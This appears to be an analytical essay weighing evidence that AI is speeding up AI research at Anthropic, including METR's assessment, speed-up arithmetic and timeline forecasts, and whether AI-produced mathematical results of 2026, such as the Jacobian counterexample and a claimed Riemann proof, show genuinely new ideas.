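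A speed-up in one step of research usually produces a smaller speed-up in the next, so the speed-up in coding can be several times larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

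Besides writing code, researchers choose experiments, interpret results and talk to colleagues. Economists often combine such inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power, or weight, that reflects its importance and multiplies the results. If coding has a weight of one third and nothing else changes, eight times as much code gives 8<sup>1/3</sup> = 2 times as much research. With a weight of one half, it gives 2.8 times as much. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models. All of them gave a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.

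People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing.

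Faster researchers still have to test their ideas by training models, which takes time and computing power. Suppose a project needs five days of thinking and coding and five days of experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiments still take five days, speeding up the other work can at most double the pace.

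This example is too pessimistic if researchers can use their extra time to design smaller experiments or catch mistakes before a run starts. A Cobb-Douglas function allows for that. If labour and computing power matter equally, ten times as much labour produces about 3.2 (√10) times as much research with the same number of chips.

Better algorithms are also only one source of AI progress. Companies get the rest from larger training runs and more data, and faster research doesn't directly increase either. If algorithms normally account for a share s of progress, and they now improve x times as fast, the overall speed-up is

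s × x + (1 − s)

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before METR's study of Anthropic, puts s at perhaps 60% or 80%. It estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. With s at 60%, the formulas above give a similar answer, since the square root of 1.6 is about 1.26 and 0.6 × 1.26 + 0.4 is about 1.16.

The same calculation can run backwards, from a measured speed-up in AI progress to the speed-up in research labour needed to explain it. With s at 60%, the results are:

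| Overall AI progress | Progress in algorithms | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.7 times as fast | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 2 times as fast | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 3 times as fast | 4.3 times | 19 times |

A modest-looking speed-up in AI progress implies a very large one in research labour, unless something else helped. Cotra (2026) makes this argument about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, and estimates that researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast to double the pace of progress. Sustaining that pace takes an even larger speed-up, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so she suggests they may now be working about ten times as fast.

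Cotra describes a tenfold speed-up as researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than each researcher becoming a team of ten. A company probably couldn't get the same effect by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same measure, which it calls serial labor acceleration. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached a factor of four by spring 2026. If Cotra is right, Anthropic passed that level within months.

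### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about the whole loop comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

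METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

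The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the recent rise only corrects that error. Other companies may also tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR could not determine which explanation was right.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet produce major advances in the core of model training, though researchers had seen early hints that it might soon be able to. So far, then, the acceleration comes from people working with AI, and it doesn't show what would happen without their insight.

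Outsiders can't check most of this. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR adds that much of this material could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

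There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its framing and small sample, and noted that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked this person's work. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the forecasters he cites, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

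Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration.

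### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used ratings from its own models, so the 26% figure could be far off. Rating errors are less likely to explain such a large rise in six months, unless the way the models rated the work also changed.

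Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The date depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same figures, which is a shape researchers often use to model the spread of a new technology, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by the end of January 2027.

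Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining tasks differ in kind from those already automated. A research group might let Claude lead all the data cleaning, testing and routine experiments but still rely on three people to decide what to study. The percentage of work led by Claude would look high despite that reliance.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

Part of the rise in Anthropic's scores may be a single jump. Scores rose sharply with Mythos, a line of models larger than the company's Opus models. Moving to a larger kind of model can bring a large gain, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Mowshowitz notes that, based only on Anthropic's public models, one can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. However, scores kept rising quickly among the unreleased models METR saw, which is evidence against this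 argument.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used an AI model to redraw METR's graph in several ways. A mixture of the two patterns, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. On this reading, the acceleration is real but smaller than a doubling of the growth rate. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell the two patterns apart.

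Computing power may have contributed to the acceleration in a way that METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover, because a company can give its researchers many more chips for experiments without changing the growth of its main training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers this a likely driver. He had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position after further thought.

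If Tadepalli is right, working backwards from overall progress overestimates how much research labour has sped up. Suppose algorithms improved 2.2 times as fast, as an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies. If computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend, research labour would have to be 4.7 times as fast. If there were twice as much computing power, about 2.3 times as fast would be enough. Readers cannot rule out either case without the redacted data, and the two imply very different things about how much AI can now do.

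A faster trend isn't by itself evidence of a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, and a new training method seems to have caused that change. However, METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so the later doubling comes on top of that earlier acceleration.

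Employees' reports can't settle the matter either. Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift from internal models, close to her own estimate of tenfold. But METR had already found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and these employees work for a company that says AI is transforming research.

Together, these points make some AI-driven acceleration likely but leave its size quite uncertain. A factor of 1.3 would be consistent with several of METR's own analyses and would imply far less about how soon AI could take over research.

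### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, issued five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This equals 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7), and it puts the real world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

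All of the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, although the forecasters are urging companies to pause.

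In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The largest single reason for the change was METR's assessment. The group used several methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing worthwhile experiments keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
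| Labour uplift | The help employees say they get from AI keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for the share of work AI does continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of ability | Each further point on the capabilities index brings a larger gain in research speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | AI can improve itself through software alone, without more chips | Some time in 2027 |
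| Filtered simulation | The group's existing model is right, in those runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods don't account for automation speeding up research further, which could make their dates too late. The forecasters also acknowledge that employees' reports may be too optimistic, which could make some of the dates too early.

The group's model produces thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions about factors such as the value of computing power. For the filtered simulation, the forecasters kept only the futures in which AI-driven progress in November 2026 matched their estimate from METR's figures, and took the median date from those. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because progress had then grown less steeply than in most of the runs.

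Very few runs pass the first test. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, the model's probability that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November was less than 4%. A rough calculation shows why. Kokotajlo had estimated a coding uplift of 2 in August, with AI's contribution doubling every five months, so the uplift would reach about 2.5 by mid-November. Even if AI helped with all research that much, the formulas above give an overall speed-up of only about 1.35, while a speed-up of 1.7 needs research labour to be almost five times as fast.

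Lifland and colleagues changed both the numbers and the structure of their model to find out what was wrong with it, but came to no strong conclusion. This weakens the forecast from the filtered runs. A model in which the present was so improbable may be wrong in ways that also affect its predictions for 2027, and choosing its most unusual runs doesn't correct for that.

The model may also have been roughly right and the measurement wrong. Someone who put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up at 4% in August would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds. METR's assessment is good evidence, but METR wouldn't be surprised by a much lower figure. A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability only to about 29%. The forecasters can fairly reply that they never trusted their model completely and had other evidence too, including Anthropic's data on automation.

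As in August, the group's methods share most of their evidence, so their agreement adds little support. Most of the methods extrapolate from measurements of one company over about a year. Other forecasters working in 2026 got much later dates from simpler assumptions. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its staff's informal research, includes an eight-parameter model that Kwa published in February, which predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Kwa made that forecast before most of the acceleration, so an updated one would probably give an earlier date.

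### Whether the acceleration will compound

Cotra's argument goes further than most of the AI Futures Project's methods. If AI has already doubled the pace of progress, the better models this produces should speed up researchers even more. She calculates that naively extrapolating this process implies superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation depends on how much progress each doubling of the pace requires. Suppose, to simplify, that progress now runs at twice its old pace, and that the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next two years' worth takes one year, the following two take six months, then three months, and so on. The total never exceeds two years, however much progress is needed. But if each doubling requires twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes a full year. Progress still becomes very fast, but over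 many years.

The measurements so far cover only the first doubling, so they can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive and her estimate of labour uplift very uncertain, with much higher or lower values plausible. She didn't take part in METR's project or see the redacted evidence. Her own account of diminishing returns also counts against the extrapolation, because the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate and AI has to give them more and more help to keep progress at its new pace.

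Tom Davidson, who estimated how long the search for AGI might take in 2021, thinks the question is whether the loop is strong enough to speed itself up with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what METR's findings show about each part of it:

- **From more capable AI to more research labour.** This link looks much stronger than he had thought. Scores rose by about two years' worth of progress, while the useful labour available to researchers seems to have grown by far more than he would have expected from that.
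- **From more labour to more research.** Here he has changed his mind only slightly. Faster progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without more chips. It doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of chips will limit progress to several times its present pace.
- **From more research to more capable AI.** This link seems a little stronger, because some of the acceleration apparently came from progress being easier than before.

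Davidson adds that some better algorithms may work only in very large training runs. If so, even very fast researchers would have to wait for larger data centres before they could discover or use them. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

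Davidson concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence for earlier automation of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which "could still go either way". This seems a better reading than the extrapolation. A company might automate most of its research in 2027 and then, limited by its chips, move at three or four times the old pace for years. That would still be extremely fast, and AGI could arrive soon afterwards if current methods are nearly sufficient.

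### Working faster on the wrong research

Speeding up research helps only if researchers are working on the right ideas. Benson-Tilsen objects that the leading companies are working on the wrong ones, and that AI will at most about double the pace of work on the right ones.

Even someone who rejects the first part of the objection can use the second to see how much a speed-up is worth. If a missing idea has a certain chance of being found in three years at the old pace, and research on it goes u times as fast, three years contain 3u years' worth of work. The chance becomes 1 − (1 − q)<sup>u</sup>, where q is the original chance:

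| Chance at the old pace | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 25% | 44% | 76% | 94% |

AI assistance therefore raises the forecast most, in percentage points, for people who already thought the idea might be found soon. If research is five times as fast, someone who starts at 25%, the figure Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gave for a discovery like the transformer, has good reason to expect the idea within three years, but someone who starts at 1% still doesn't. These figures assume that discoveries come at random and that the speed-up applies fully to the research in question. If it applies only to other research, the probabilities stay at the values in the table's first column.

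METR's assessment doesn't refute this objection, because it measures progress on well-specified tasks, which Benson-Tilsen considers a poor guide to general intelligence. The calculation that researchers are four to nine times as fast also treats all research labour as interchangeable. An average that high could come from enormous gains in coding and routine experiments, with little change in how often researchers have deep new ideas.

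He has less support for the claim that the companies are working on the wrong things. Demski thinks AI could help people test neglected ideas. If the missing idea is among them, faster ordinary research could find it without any new insight from AI.

Forecasts such as the AI Futures Project's face a further difficulty because a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is by definition better at research than the best humans. If those humans sometimes originate ideas of the kind Benson-Tilsen has in mind, a SAR must be able to do so too. A forecaster who says that a SAR will find whatever is missing may then be assuming that the SAR already has the most important missing ability. Extending a trend in research taste doesn't remove this problem, because choosing well among possible experiments and thinking of a new kind of experiment may require different abilities.

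The forecaster can avoid circular reasoning by relying on AI that falls short of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). AI that makes people five times as fast could help them find the missing ability even if the AI lacks it. But people would still need the insight, and the forecast would depend on how much AI speeds up that part of their work, which nobody has measured.

Tadepalli raises a similar doubt about the stage after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research soon, but think it will need data from other fields before it can outperform experts there. A SAR could design a better way to learn medicine or management, for example, but might still have to wait for records of how patients and companies respond. In the AI Futures Project's model, the step from a SAR to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything is one more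 milestone of AI research. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, so its findings give people who expect progress to stall at that later step no reason to change their minds.

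## Whether AI systems now produce new ideas

Sceptics name originating ideas as AI's missing ability more often than any other, and the mathematical results of 2026 put that claim to the test. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had written down what he expected. In his dialogue with Demski, posted on 15 July 2025, he listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do "in the next few years":

- Come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as the ones people come up with.
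- Do insightful science on their own.
- Perform as well as the models of the time with 300 times less training data.

He later thought he should have written 1,000 or 3,000 times. He meant that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age 40 would not match the leading models. The best gains in data efficiency so far are closer to tenfold, so the third prediction has held.

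If "a few years" means three, the predictions run until mid-2028. The first two also have conditions that are easy to overlook, since a proof of a famous conjecture does not count as a concept, and a model has not done something on its own if an expert steered the work.

### Results, combinations and concepts

Demski pointed out that novelty alone is a very low standard. If human knowledge means everything people have written down, a pocket calculator goes beyond that knowledge whenever it multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before.

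Combining known ideas in a way nobody has tried is harder, and many good theorems come from this. Forming a new concept is different again. Mathematicians invented the group in the nineteenth century to study the solutions of equations, and later generations used it in geometry, physics and chemistry. A concept like this is valuable mostly for what other people later do with it.

In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that AI would do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, roughly those that someone can solve by working with existing concepts. He expected AI to do less well at building many concepts for understanding some material, then treating those concepts as the new material and building on them. He acknowledged that he could be wrong about how algebraic any given problem is.

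In 2025 the results were still modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by trial and selection, on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area could have found any one of the improvements within months.

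### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs if they are the corners of a unit square, and five if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought the maximum grows barely faster than *n*, eventually staying below *n*<sup>1.01</sup>, or *n* to any other fixed power above 1. The disproof shows that for some such power, the maximum does not eventually stay below it. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

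*Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". He thought, however, that no human should get credit for the solution. On his account, the model found a new use for existing theory without anyone showing it how.

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July, and mathematicians have analysed that result in more detail. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. It implied that if a polynomial map always gives different outputs for nearby inputs, it must also give different outputs for distant ones. Some other kinds of map break this rule. They behave like a spiral staircase seen from above, where neighbouring steps lie over different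 parts of the floor but steps a full turn apart lie over the same part.

The AI model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that always separates nearby inputs but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output. People chose the problem but seem to have done little else. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested it, and that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, had the model work on it during the football World Cup final. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the map by computer on the day Alpöge announced it.

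The mathematician Terence Tao then looked for the reason it works. As Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a blind search would almost certainly have failed. For the map to separate nearby inputs, an expression called its determinant has to be constant. With polynomials of degree seven, the determinant can have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, while the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives somewhat lower counts, but his point is the same.)

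His reconstruction starts from multiplication. Multiplying *x* − 1 by (*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) gives the same cubic as multiplying *x* − 2 by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3), or *x* − 3 by (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one can therefore send three different inputs to the same output.

Tao then adds an equation that fixes the scale of the two factors and stops them from sharing a root. A small change to the cubic now moves its roots only slightly, so it is still clear which root came from the linear factor, and nearby inputs stay distinct. Tao must still restrict the inputs so that they form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He considers three types of restriction and finds one that works, but writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

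Mathematicians already knew all of these ingredients, so the counterexample seems to have needed only a new combination of them, not a new concept. Benson-Tilsen would expect this from a highly algebraic problem. But Tao's explanation came afterwards and doesn't show how the model found the map. The two-dimensional case is still open.

### Extending what mathematicians had started

In August 2026, an attempt to have Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic described it as an unintended by-product of the request and an extension of mathematicians' ideas. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, gave it more credit, telling Scientific American that the problem had been "in need of a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

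Maynard's comment is among the best evidence that AI does more than rearrange what it has learned, because he is an expert and was judging the idea rather than the fame of the problem. However, an idea that works in one proof may not become a concept that other mathematicians use.

Other results depended more clearly on human work. Quanta Magazine describes a technique by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down. They combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that is not well behaved. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, with a rough outside force acting on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used language models to extend the work to smooth forces, and Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this possible.

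In November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the announcements made the same day by how "digested" they were, with this human-readable proof first and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis last.

### The Riemann hypothesis

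There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating them is too high by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in estimating the number of primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*, which is one million when *x* is a trillion.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) lists checks by Rubinstein and others, all of which the proof passed. Within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines.

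*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge had spent months working with Claude. He had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

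His example concerns an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point. A polynomial of degree 100 can vanish at most 100 times in total, so if someone constructs one that vanishes ten times at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most ten solutions.

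Multiplicity depends on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so the proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over numbers up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and said there had been tens like it.

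The theta lift is a known tool, but using a chain of that length as a substitute for multiplicity might be a new concept, though it is too early to tell. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

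Claude did not produce the proof alone. According to Quanta, it needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent results. Torres contrasts it with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The only detailed account of how Alpöge and Claude divided the work also comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude. Still, his examples suggest that Claude contributed some of the ideas and did not only fill in the steps.

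His timeline starts with another AI-produced result on Stepanov's method, which OpenAI had announced on 6 October. If that result gave him his starting point, a mathematician built on an idea from AI within six weeks. That would be closer than any famous proof to what Benson-Tilsen predicted would not happen, although the prediction was about "many" such ideas and this would be only one.

### Permanents and determinants

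Three days after the Riemann announcement, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. For a square table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger square tables, both have one term for every way of choosing one number from each row and column. With 20 rows, each has about 2.4 billion billion terms.

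The minus signs give a computer a shortcut for finding the determinant, which takes only a few thousand operations for 20 rows. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Scott Aaronson describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) and reports that both have versions in Lean.

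In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the theorem the most important result of the year in his field "for now". But a theorem's importance doesn't show what kind of idea its proof needed. By early December, the proofs had been public for less than two weeks, far too short a time for other mathematicians to adopt a concept from them.

### Old methods taken further

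*Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports a case less favorable to AI. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2*x* + 1, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32.

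The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit, and another record curve doesn't settle the question. AI made people much better at carrying out an existing idea here, which is useful but gives no evidence that AI can come up with a new one.

Most human mathematicians also spend their careers extending other people's techniques, so relying on an old method is not a weakness peculiar to AI. Such reliance counts against AI only if AI keeps failing at problems that known techniques can't solve, and after the November results that pattern is hard to find.

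### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

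For more than three centuries nobody could prove Fermat's last theorem, but the attempts helped to create much of modern number theory. If a machine had produced a proof in 1800 that nobody could read, it would have settled the question without giving mathematicians the ideas that came from those attempts.

This argument is mainly about what mathematics is for, and AI could have many ideas and still leave people without understanding. But it also explains why proofs are poor evidence about concepts. People usually have to understand a hard problem to solve it, so their solution is a good sign of understanding. Benson-Tilsen argued that this kind of inference fails for AI, as it did with fluent conversation.

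Even a readable version of a proof can mislead. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found, according to Torres's summary, that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluid equations did not correspond to the written proof. Someone who studies the written proof may therefore learn nothing about the idea that made the Lean proof work.

According to The Decoder, Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter, how to present them and what goals to pursue. So far people have mostly done this. They chose the unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis long before AI solved them. The August result is a partial exception, because nobody had asked for it.

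### Work that a computer cannot mark

A computer can check a proof, so an AI system working on one gets unusually clear feedback. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". That would cover a great deal, including much of AI research, but not work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduces a benchmark that covers some of that work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the paper met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's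 GPT-6 Astra.

A rise that steep in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the view that AI improves only where a computer can mark the answers, but it is much weaker evidence of originality. A freelance client has already decided what is worth making and written a brief, which a competent professional can usually satisfy with familiar techniques. The best model still failed nearly three in five projects.

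Insightful science is a harder standard, and the evidence that AI meets it is weaker. If mathematics counts as a science, the August result arguably meets Benson-Tilsen's second condition once, since an expert said it contained a real idea and nobody had asked for it. Outside mathematics, METR's findings are evidence against AI meeting the condition, both in the tests that AI designed for METR's researchers and in AI's work alone at Anthropic.

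### What is left of the objection

People who say that AI cannot produce new ideas may mean several different things, and the results of 2026 affect each of them differently:

| Version of the objection | Most relevant evidence | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI can only repeat what people have written | The Jacobian counterexample | Refuted |
| AI's new results are small ones that an expert could find in months | The unit distance, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs | Refuted |
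| People have to supply the decisive ideas | The August result and the single-prompt results, against Alpöge's months of guidance | Much weaker |
| AI makes progress only where a computer can check the answer | The Remote Labor Index | Weaker for skilled work, untouched for original work |
| AI combines known concepts but does not build many new ones that others use | Maynard's judgment and the chain of theta lifts | Somewhat weaker, but standing |
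| AI does not decide which questions are worth asking | People chose nearly all the problems | Standing |

Benson-Tilsen's predictions mostly concern whether AI builds new concepts that others use, so he can accept every proof of 2026 and still be right.

The proofs should still make him less confident in his view. Suppose that in July 2025 someone thought it 70% likely that AI lacked the ability to form concepts. They might have given AI a 2% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 if it lacked that ability, and a 10% chance if it had it. The proof is then five times as likely if AI has the ability, so the 70% should fall to about 32%.

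After the event, the same person might decide that the Riemann hypothesis needed less concept-building than everyone had thought and raise the 2% to 8%, in which case their estimate falls only to 65%. This kind of correction can be reasonable, since Benson-Tilsen had warned that he might misjudge how algebraic a problem was, but it is a poor fit for the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky notes that people had named the hypothesis for decades as the sign to watch for, so nobody picked it afterwards because it suited AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035.

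### Tests that the surviving versions could fail

Benson-Tilsen accepted one precise test, proposed by a commenter on *Views on when AGI comes*. A system that has never seen any human mathematics would start only from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It would have to solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The system would have to build its own concepts because it could not borrow existing ones, such as prime numbers or triangles.

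Benson-Tilsen replied that success "would be really crazy to see" and would probably mean that his first prediction had failed. He would have been much less sure of this if the threshold had been 25% of the problems. The threshold is clear, but AI companies have little reason to build such a system when human mathematics is freely available. Failure would also be weak evidence of how useful ordinary models are for research. Hassabis's Einstein Test, which limits a system to the physics of 1911, has similar strengths and weaknesses.

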